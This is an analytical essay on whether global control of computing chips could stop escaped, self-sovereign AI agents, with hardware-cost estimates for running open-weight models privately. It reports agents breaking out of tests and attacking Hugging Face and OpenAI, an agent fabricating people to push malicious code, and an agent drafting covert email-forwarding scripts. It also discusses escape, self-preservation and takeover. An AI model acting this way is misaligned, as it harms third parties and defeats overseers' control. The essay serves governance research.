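# Whether global control of computing power could stop autonomous AI agents, and whether one failure would be final

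## Why computing power might be a means of controlling AI agents

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking, limiting or monitoring the chips it needs. "Compute" means both those chips and the calculations they perform. Governments already subsidise chip factories at home and restrict exports of advanced chips to rival states, and they have at times required companies to report their largest computations. A newer question is whether compute governance could also stop AI agents that have escaped their developers' control. An AI agent is a model set up to plan and take actions over many steps with software tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Every agent needs chips to run, so a government that controls the chips might be able to stop the agent.

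An incident in July 2026 shows the idea in its simplest form. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment onto the internet and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay about the incident, points out that the agents never copied themselves anywhere. They ran on OpenAI's own machines the whole time, and as a last resort somebody could have unplugged those machines. Stopping agents through compute depends on their always running on machines that can be shut off, and on somebody with the authority to do so knowing where those machines are.

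### Chips, weights and copies

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. To train the model, a developer feeds it vast amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. One arithmetic operation on a chip is a FLOP ("floating-point operation"), and the total number of FLOP is the standard measure of how much compute a training run used. Most of the chips that do this work are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Analysts commonly use Nvidia's H100 as a yardstick, counting other chips in "H100-equivalents" according to their relative performance.

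Rough arithmetic shows why training takes so many chips. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) noted that no developer had yet used that much. The European Union's AI Act adds duties from $10^{25}$ operations. An H100 chip performs very roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, so one chip would need $10^{11}$ seconds, or a little over three thousand years, to reach the American threshold. Ten thousand chips would need about four months, and longer in practice, because chips never work at full speed for months on end.

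Inference is the running of a finished model, as opposed to its training. A chip, or a small group of chips, loads the model's weights, takes in some text and calculates what should come next. One running copy is an instance. The same file of weights can support one instance or a million, on any number of machines, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can start another. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. An agent is an instance connected to software that carries out the commands the model outputs, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step, perhaps hundreds of times.

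Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that the typical agent today depends on computing power, accounts and money that a human operator supplies. They call such an agent trivial to stop, because the operator can end the process or cancel its passwords. Their paper is about agents that might one day do without the operator.

Inference as a whole uses more compute than training, although one instance uses very little. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its AI workload. The total is large because companies run many copies for many customers. A government looking for inference will easily find the large data centres that serve millions of people, but one particular instance is much harder to find.

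### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest early case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They list three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms (the methods that turn data into a model) and compute. They add that all three require human talent. They argue that compute is the easiest input for governments to control, because governments can detect it, withhold it and count it, and because very few firms make it.

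Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and need permits and grid connections. The paper cites an estimate that there were only about 140 data centres in the largest class in 2023. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put a cluster underground or inside some other industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are calculating.

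Computing power can be withheld because a chip is a physical object with limited capacity. Capacity that one person is using is unavailable to others, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect anyone else. An intruder loses access once the owner notices. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone who has downloaded them can pass them on at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

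The simplest advantage of computing power is that it can be measured. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed and memory, so a regulator can write a threshold into law and check it. Researchers' talent can't be measured this way, and the usual proxies, such as citation counts, are poor.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) still described the supply chain as extremely concentrated.

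Sastry and colleagues rate each input on these properties, and they rate the finished model too:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to count | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

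These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and several of the paper's nineteen authors had an interest in the matter because they worked at OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, who also wrote the paper itself, calls it healthy for readers to be suspicious of this. Still, the ratings for compute seem right for the large clusters the authors had in mind.

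The last column shows that a trained model, like data and algorithms, is hard to detect and count. Its one high rating reflects the small number of companies that can build such a model, which offers little protection once a company publishes the weights or someone steals them. A government that wants to control a finished model therefore has to do so through the chips that could run it, and there may be few of those.

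### The gap between training and running

The difficulty, according to Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Training therefore takes at least roughly a thousand times as many GPUs as running the model.

Most of the reasons for thinking that compute can be governed are weaker at the small end of that ratio. A few GPUs don't need a special building or a new power line. A regulator can still count them, but only by setting the threshold so low that it also covers universities and small businesses. The concentrated supply chain helps regulators control chips that haven't been made yet, but it helps much less with chips that buyers already own. Disconnecting chips still works, but only if someone knows which chips to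 disconnect.

Sastry and colleagues, who made the original case for compute governance, acknowledge that individual copies of a model run on so little compute that finding the computers is extremely difficult. They see this as a reason for compute governance, because regulators who cannot hope to find every copy of a dangerous model should step in earlier, when a developer needs thousands of chips to make one. They also recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. That is sensible advice for regulating training, but it would leave unregulated the machines on which a stray agent could run.

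Barnett's own plan is similar. States would prohibit training above a set number of operations, move all clusters over a certain size into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory to ensure they go only to those centres. People could keep running existing models, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. He uses that term for models that could directly cause large-scale harm, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. If a developer trained such a model, the plan would also have to cover inference, and inspectors would need to monitor even small clusters. He thinks this might be prohibitively difficult and that not training the model would cost far less.

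On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that administers export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). Earlier controls dealt mainly with shipping chips, but this one also covers renting them out. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or certain other countries more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. Suppliers must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' identity and ownership.

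ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* converts the threshold to about 760 H100s and describes that as a very small cluster. It is small for training, since at the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. But it could run many agents. Sastry and colleagues guessed in 2024 that one copy of a large model might need a few dozen chips. Even on that figure, a customer could run about twenty copies and stay under the threshold, and Barnett's "few GPUs" would allow many more. The rule's purpose, as the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports, is to limit China's use of American chips for training. A government that wanted to stop agents could not just use the same threshold.

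### The argument in five premises

Some people conclude from all this that no control of compute could keep agents in check. The writer of the Hyperdimensional essay is one of them. He expects "self-sovereign" agents, which pay for their own operation and can move or copy themselves between hosts without a human sponsor, and he calls their arrival inevitable. No regulation, he says, will prevent it, and that includes a ban on open-weight models. Set out in steps, a strong version of the argument goes like this:

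1. An agent needs compute to run.
2. No global control of compute will be complete.
3. Some agent will therefore run outside it.
4. One such agent is enough to establish a lasting presence.
5. That presence cannot be removed.

The conclusion is that regulation must succeed every time and cannot recover from its first failure.

People on every side of the question accept the first premise. The need for compute gives regulators something they can control, and even Hyperdimensional calls it the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI. The second premise concerns states at least as much as chips, because "complete" controls must cover every group of chips large enough to run a capable agent, in every country, including countries that never agreed to any controls.

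The third premise concerns an agent actually running in the gap in the controls. This could happen if thieves stole a model's weights, an agent copied itself out, or somebody released one on purpose. Hyperdimensional reports meetings with people, some of them with considerable resources, who say they intend to release one.

The fourth premise concerns how one running copy becomes something that lasts. Qu and colleagues propose, as a testable condition, that a population of agents persists when new copies start up faster than anyone takes the old ones down. The fifth premise concerns what people could still do afterwards, and Barnett comes close to stating it when he rates the release of an autonomous model as almost impossible to reverse.

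The first half of the conclusion, that regulation must succeed every time, depends on the first four premises. The second half, that regulation cannot recover from a failure, depends on the fifth as well. Someone who accepted the first four but rejected the fifth would expect regulation to fail at some point, and would then ask how long the repair would take and what it would cost. If the fourth premise were false, stray agents might appear now and then and die out, as small outbreaks of a disease do.

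People who accept much of the argument also disagree about what to do. Barnett wants governments to build the means of restraint early, because he sees no clear sign that would warn them before they pass a point of no return (the moment after which they can no longer impose a control that was once possible). The Hyperdimensional writer wants societies to prepare to live with self-sovereign agents, starting with an identification system that would let lawful agents trade and shut criminal ones out.

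Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, expects many rogue AIs within a few years, according to his remarks in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026). He considers a strategy of pure containment or alignment (training models to act as their developers intend) wishful thinking. But he doubts the result will be nearly as catastrophic as people predict, because loss of control is "a matter of degree". If he is right about that, "failure" in the conclusion could mean anything from a few weak agents that soon run out of money to a large population with substantial resources.

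## What counts as an unrestricted agent

An unrestricted instance is a running agent that no developer, provider or government can in practice stop. The argument's third premise is that at least one will exist. Most news coverage in 2026 was instead about "rogue" agents, which misbehave but may run on machines that their owners could switch off at any moment. An unrestricted instance need not be rogue, since it may be doing exactly what its owner wanted.

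"Developer" here means the company that trained the model, and "provider" means a company that rents out the model or the machines. The agent's owner is deliberately left off the list. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own chips, where the police cannot find them, could unplug it. But if he doesn't want to, that doesn't help anyone else, and the instance counts as unrestricted.

The words "in practice" rule out powers that exist only on paper, such as a court order against a data centre in a country that ignores the court. They don't specify how soon a company must notice an agent's misbehaviour to count as having control. A company that could end an agent within minutes, but hasn't noticed that it is misbehaving, still has control and is using it badly. If it took a year to notice, that would be hard to tell apart from having no control, and there is no obvious cutoff between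 the two cases.

### Rogue, escaped and self-sovereign

A rogue agent acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, whether or not they can still stop it. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) divides such behaviour into four types. An agent breaks in when it gains access to somebody else's system without permission, and breaks out when it leaves the environment that was supposed to contain it. In a full escape, the model gets away from its developer's machines, and in insider infiltration, an agent works against an organisation from within. In October 2026 Sourbut wrote that agents had already broken in and broken out, while full escape and infiltration were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

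A developer may still be able to shut down an agent that has broken out, because the agent can send commands to computers all over the internet while its model keeps running where it ran before. In a full escape, the weights are copied elsewhere and the developer loses the power to stop that copy, though other people keep whatever power they have to stop it. If the copy runs on a rented server, for example, the rental company can close the account. If nobody runs the copy, it is just a large file and can't act.

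Self-sovereignty is about how an agent keeps going. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without a person overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can acquire and spend enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, which makes it hard for any single actor to shut it down alone.
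- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

Hyperdimensional's paraphrase makes these properties more demanding. The essay explains operational independence as an agent's ability to decide what it wants to do, whereas Qu and colleagues require only that it work unsupervised, so an agent pursuing a goal set by its maker would meet their requirement. The essay also describes an agent that moves its own weights between infrastructure providers. Qu and colleagues, however, include calls to a model among the agent's running costs and mention services that sell access to models for cryptocurrency. A self-sovereign agent by their definition could therefore rent its model without ever having the weights, and the company supplying the model could refuse to serve the agent if it could tell which customer the agent was.

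So a self-sovereign agent may not be unrestricted. Persistence in the paper's sense means that no single actor can stop the agent, but a cloud company, a model provider and a government might be able to stop it together. An unrestricted instance may also depend on a person, in which case it isn't self-sovereign. The man with the hidden machine pays its electricity bill, and his agent will stop running if he loses interest, runs out of money or gets arrested.

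### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels, each with its own weak point. Level 1 is today's typical agent, which its human sponsor can switch off. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds and earns at least what it costs to run. But it still depends on one host, or on an account tied to somebody's identity, so shutting down that instance disables it no matter how much money it has.

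A Level 3 agent can start new instances elsewhere, pass on its keys, memory and instructions, and carry on without human help. It then persists as a lineage of copies rather than as any one instance. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and reverse those that fail, which helps it cope when platforms change their rules or defences.

Level 3 is a problem for the five-premise argument, which relies on a single instance that nobody can stop. A lineage may not contain any such instance. Each server's owner might be able to delete the copy on it, but the lineage could still survive because nobody deletes the copies fast enough. The argument can allow for this if "one such agent" in the fourth premise covers a lineage as well as an instance.

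A person may also keep some control at the higher levels. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, every copy draws on a single wallet set up by the developer, who can hold back the whole population by withdrawing the money. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier than those that leave each copy financially independent, because developers want to be paid.

### The incidents of 2026

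The July intrusion into Hugging Face involved far more agents than early reports suggested. OpenAI was testing its models on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Some wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and a few refused. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. They then attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting down the runs.

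These agents had both broken out and broken in, so they were rogue by any reasonable standard, but they were nowhere near self-sovereign. ITWeb checked them against the requirements and found that they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. They ran code on other companies' machines, but others paid for all of those machines, and the weights stayed with OpenAI. ITWeb concluded that the agents were certainly persistent but not sovereign. They were at Level 1 on Qu and colleagues' scale, with OpenAI as their unwitting sponsor.

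They did not act much like agents trying to survive, either. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* describes some that took steps they expected to end their own run, because the results might help the others. (A lineage could do rather well out of members like that, so this is only mildly reassuring.)

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, nevertheless counts the episode as a "significant loss of control" because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. According to the article, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Russell has a good case under that definition because OpenAI plainly failed to constrain the agents, although it did stop them.

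OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, reports that Anthropic found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs, in which its Claude models had compromised the real systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that a mistake in setting up the tests had given the models internet access. It also lists a similar case from May, in which a Google Gemini model breached three companies. The models in these cases did not have to escape their test environments first.

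Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent of runs. Investigators found no resulting harm. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The 8 per cent rate is far higher than Anthropic's, but AISI designed its tests to show the most that the models could do, and neither figure is much evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

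Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) groups the Hugging Face and AISI cases together as agents evading containment. Mint's *A user's guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* is more careful, noting that testers had given the models internet access in many of the year's incidents, while in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's model had got out of an environment with no direct internet connection. That difference matters for judging how good the containment was, but it did not affect the testers' ability to shut the models down, which they kept throughout.

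### Agents that rent a model, and agents that somebody lets go

ColonistOne is an agent that Jack Parnell, a software developer in Norfolk, England, set up in February 2026 to market a social network for AI agents. Between June and September it sent 2,150 emails to journalists and academics, asking whether it had discovered something new in their fields. Parnell hadn't expected this but chose not to stop it, so "rogue" seems the wrong word. He told Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* that the agent runs on a Claude model, costs him about $80 to $100 a month, and would lose its model if Anthropic stopped offering him the service.

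ColonistOne is therefore at Level 1, despite its independent manner, and either Anthropic or Parnell could stop it. Anthropic's refusal might not be final, because the agent's continuity depends on about 460 memory notes on Parnell's disk, which he could connect to another company's model. To cut off such an agent permanently, every supplier of a sufficiently capable model would have to refuse it, and even that would stop working once an open-weight model was good enough for the job.

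Agents on a platform called iLands look more like Level 2. They sell small services for tokens and go dormant when the tokens run out. In August and September, some of them emailed strangers to plead for work, saying that they might soon die. KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026) traces the emails to what looks like faulty code, which made the agents wrongly believe they were running out of tokens. Their economy also belongs to one platform, whose operator could presumably switch off any agent, even one with tokens left.

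An owner who deliberately gives up control of an open-weight agent is a harder case. Some people have told Hyperdimensional's writer that they intend to do this, either as performance art or because they believe that mere computation can never be unsafe. Suppose one of them connects a downloaded model to some software tools and a cryptocurrency wallet, starts it on a rented server and destroys his own passwords. The developer can't recall the published weights, and the owner can no longer control the agent. But the server company can still delete it, and a government can order the company to do so. The agent becomes unrestricted only if it moves to machines whose owners won't stop it and that no government can find or reach.

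This agent might never be rogue, because it would be doing what the person who released it intended. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". According to Eurasia Review, the term covers significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. An agent whose operator told it to go out and survive would seem to fall outside that definition, at least at first.

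| Case | Against its operators' intentions? | Broke out? | Weights copied out? | Pays its own way? | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | Yes | No | No | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Yes | No, online by mistake | No | No | Anthropic |
| AISI's tests | Yes | No, online on purpose | No | No | AISI |
| ColonistOne | No | No | No | No | Parnell or Anthropic |
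| iLands agents | No | No | No | Only in tokens | The platform |
| Released open-weight agent (hypothetical) | Perhaps not | No need | Already public | Perhaps | Its host, if anyone can find it |

### The dispute over "rogue"

The word "rogue" used to suggest something much worse than the events of 2026. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay from the early days of powerful chatbots, described AI systems that might act autonomously and cause catastrophic harm. Journalists now use the word for an agent that gets into a database.

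Many critics object to calling any software "rogue". A technology-law scholar argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* that only humans go rogue. Software that pursues a fixed objective will try every available way of reaching it, the scholar argues, and people who fail to specify limits shouldn't be surprised. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic as saying Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Newport blames the design in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calling it "spectacularly negligent" to equip a language model with hacking tools and let it run for days with nobody watching.

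The law scholar thinks that "rogue" makes the agents sound as if they were beyond their makers' control, when the makers could have done a good deal. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, says that the word lets companies avoid blame, and adds that the agents' actions were unexpected but not restricted. He was writing about other incidents, disclosed by OpenAI in September, in which its agents got into Australian and American government databases. He may be right that those actions were not restricted, but he would be wrong to say so of the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and some of them noted that the attack was outside their task.

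The usual reply accepts most of this but denies that it is comforting. War on the Rocks argues that a system can be deceptive without malice or any wish to rebel. If it is trying for a good score, finds a shortcut and expects an examiner to look, it may hide the shortcut simply to get the score. The essay describes this explanation as more troubling than one based on human motives. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, likewise accepts that none of the cases he discusses was a rogue AI, and thinks they should worry people for that very reason.

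The same reasoning applies to survival. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* summarises *Sovereign Agents*, Ben Hayum's report for the Washington think tank CNAS. According to that summary, an agent might start trying to preserve itself because someone told it to, because its task was so long or difficult that it never ended, or because it concluded that staying in operation was the best way to do the task. None of these requires consciousness or resentment, and a badly set goal would be enough to cause at least two of them.

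Motive would be a poor basis for a definition anyway, because it is usually harder to establish than whether somebody can stop the agent, and often even developers can't establish it. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that the company suspects this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but says it is uncertain.

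The critics are right about blame, at least for the incidents of 2026. In each of the main cases, a company owned the machines or ran the tests, and it could have watched more closely. But their argument is strong only because somebody could still stop the agents. ITWeb observes that an agent that funds and copies itself leaves no operator to sanction. Whoever released it would still deserve the blame, but finding and punishing that person would not stop the agent.

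### Whether any agent has met the definition

By December 2026 nobody had publicly documented an agent that met Qu and colleagues' full definition, or any other unrestricted instance acting on its own. Hayum calls the agents that escaped in the summer "persistent" and reserves "sovereign" for those that could obtain computing power, copy themselves and resist being stopped. Even Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who fears an attempted AI takeover as early as 2027, distinguishes the Hugging Face episode from a takeover attempt. According to the summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

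In February, the developers of a platform called Conway came closest to claiming success when they said they had built an AI that could secure its own resources, reproduce and evolve without human intervention. Their word is weak evidence that it worked. According to Digi24, Hayum said that agents' abilities were still limited at that time but have advanced considerably since.

According to ITWeb, unrestricted agents are close. It says an agent needs to earn money, hold it, buy computing power and replicate, and that anyone can now buy each of these capabilities without a laboratory. But that list omits adaptation, one of the properties that Qu and colleagues consider difficult. They wrote in April that agents' attempts to improve themselves can spoil what already worked, and that small errors accumulate over long tasks. Agents have become more capable since then, so those obstacles may be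 lower now. Still, keeping all these capabilities working together for months is harder than buying them separately.

The public record is also biased towards incidents that companies can find in their own records. Anthropic found its incidents by reading its own transcripts, which it had because it ran the tests. Even then, disclosure can be slow. OpenAI's agents were using the name of a German-language wiki's administrator on 26 May, but the case became public only around the start of September, although Techdirt believes the company had known for months. An agent on a private machine would leave no transcripts for a company to search. A large population of unrestricted agents would probably have attracted attention by now, but one small agent that did nothing conspicuous could easily have gone unnoticed.

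## How much computing power a running agent needs

An agent on a private machine can go unnoticed only if the machine is unremarkable, which depends on how many chips the agent needs. That number usually depends on memory, because a model's weights must be loaded into the memory of one chip, or spread across the memory of several connected chips, before the model can run.

### From parameters to chips

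Engineers call the individual numbers in a file of weights parameters, and the memory they need is simply

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Developers traditionally store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. They can also round it to 8 bits or even 4, much as one might shorten 3.14159 to 3.14. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, rates the loss of quality as negligible at 8 bits and small at 4. A model with a trillion parameters then needs at least this many of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 GB of memory each, or of the later H200s, which have 141 GB:

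| Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | H100s (80 GB) | H200s (141 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 | 15 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 7 | 4 |

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests, especially at 4 bits, because the format adds shared scaling factors and developers often leave some parts of the model unrounded. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, so the formula gives 550 GB at 4 bits, but eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* reports a file size of 626 GB. The chips also need working memory for the text that the model is processing. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its makers' guide to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, also titled *Kimi K2.6*, recommends about 640 GB in total at 4 bits, which takes eight H100s rather than seven.

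### Running a leading open-weight model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the weights take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. The same report says K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models, and thirteenth overall, in a comparison based on more than 17,500 real sessions with agents.

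Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training its July model, Kimi K3. The two are the same size, so K3's measured requirements are a good guide to K3.1 Pro's. K3's 4-bit file is 1,561 GB, which would fit in the memory of 20 H100s. But chips usually come in machines of eight, and the software has to cut the model into equal pieces. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a tutorial from another rental company, calculates that the software can cut it into 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pieces. With 16, each piece would be too big for an H100, so Hyperstack used 32.

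That may not be a strict minimum. Lambda, a third rental company, also divides the model by layers, which would allow other numbers of chips, such as 24. Memory would be tight, though, because in Hyperstack's run the weights took up nearly a third more memory on each chip than the file size divided by the number of chips.

Chips with more memory bring the number down:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips used for Kimi K3 |
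|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 |

The H200 figure comes from vLLM's *Kimi K3*, although NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* guide lists 32 H200s. Eight B200s fall about 25 GB short of the memory needed, according to Spheron. A single machine with B300s is enough, and Runpod, which rents them out, recommends that setup for trying out agents and for light use. Ergo is smaller still, and Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* says it needs at least four GB300s, which are B300-generation chips paired with Nvidia's own processors.

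Sastry and colleagues' guess of a few dozen chips was about right for H100s, as is Barnett's "only a few GPUs" for the newest GPUs.

Hyperstack's run also shows that an operator needs little else. The official guidance for K3 didn't list the H100 as suitable hardware, but Hyperstack had the model answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software. It used four machines joined by ordinary Ethernet cable rather than specialised networking. The company has an interest in making this look easy, but it published its logs.

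The 32 chips cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a 30-day month. That was the "spot" price, at which the rental company may take the machines back whenever it needs them, so an agent that needed uninterrupted use would have to pay more. Sastry and colleagues' figure for large clusters implies about 1.25 kilowatts per H100 before cooling. Thirty-two of them would draw 40 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of thirty American homes, which would stand out in a house but not in a small factory.

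### How many agents can share a server

One loaded copy of the weights can serve several agents at once. Working memory usually limits how many, because the server has to store a record of everything each agent has recently read and written. Hyperstack's server had room for 140,352 tokens (fragments of words) and would accept up to 49 requests at a time. If 49 agents shared that room equally, each would have under 3,000 tokens, or about 2,000 words, which is enough for a chat but not for an agent in the middle of a long job. Ten agents could have about 14,000 tokens each. Hyperstack left about 10 GB free on every chip, and using all of it might roughly quadruple the number of tokens the server could hold.

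Even so, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes agent jobs of hundreds of thousands to a million tokens. One such job could fill the whole server.

Speed is less of a problem. In vLLM's tests on 16 GB300s, K3 generated 118 tokens a second for a single user, and 370 when a small model drafted several tokens ahead for K3 to check together. Both rates are far faster than a person can type. However, operators have to choose between serving one user quickly and getting the most total work out of the chips.

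K3 needs a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. It is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which work on any given token. All 2.8 trillion parameters must be in memory, but each token uses only 104 billion of them. At about two operations per active parameter, each token takes about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so running at 118 tokens a second takes about $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. A single agent therefore needs the memory of at least twenty H100s but only about a fortieth of one H100's arithmetic capacity.

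This makes a private copy of the model extremely wasteful. In tests by Amazon (2026), K3.1 Pro took an average of 21.7 minutes and cost $1.58 per software task, or about $4.40 an hour. An agent that rented 32 H100s for itself would pay about fifteen times as much. No model supplier could then cut it off, though the company that owned the chips still could. The agent would need a way to earn the money, but it could reduce the bill by sharing the cluster with other agents.

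### Running an agent on one graphics card

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters. At half a byte each, they need 17.5 GB, but the actual file is about 21 GB. Classmethod's *I tried running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Amazon SageMaker and getting streaming responses* describes running it on a small rented machine of a type that has one 24 GB chip. The best gaming cards have 24 or 32 GB of memory.

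A card of this kind draws about 450 watts when busy. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, running it continuously costs about $50 a month. It needs no rental account or special wiring, and millions of people own something similar. A limit on computing power strict enough to cover this agent would also have to cover people who use such cards for gaming.

The owner gives up some capability, though it is hard to say how much. According to a write-up by dgallitelli, a sister model with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 77.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.4 per cent. Opus 4.5 was among the best closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) in November 2025. Taken at face value, these scores put models that run on a single card a year or less behind the frontier.

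The test result shouldn't be taken at face value. The test's problems have been public for years, so a model may have seen them, or very similar ones, in training. Fixing one bug is also much easier than staying in business for months. The small machine has little memory to spare. In dgallitelli's set-up, part of the model's working state took about 13 GB per chip before the server had stored any record of the text. An operator with a single card would have to reduce that by handling fewer or shorter jobs.

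### How far open-weight models trail

Better estimates exist for open-weight models in general. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts them about 4.4 months behind the best closed models, based on data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It also cites an estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up, but two fitted curves are weak evidence for that, and Mozilla campaigns for open software.

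Amazon's tests of Ergo make the gap look wider. Amazon compared models on public benchmarks and on private tasks from its own businesses, which it keeps out of training data. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (public) | Amazon's software tasks (private) | Amazon's very long tasks (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
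| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous generation | 69.2 | 55.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous generation | 60.1 | 40.8 | 5.7 |

The open models lead on the public test but fall well behind the current closed models on the private tasks, where they still beat the previous generation. Amazon has an obvious interest in Ergo beating Kimi, but less interest in making open models as a group look weak.

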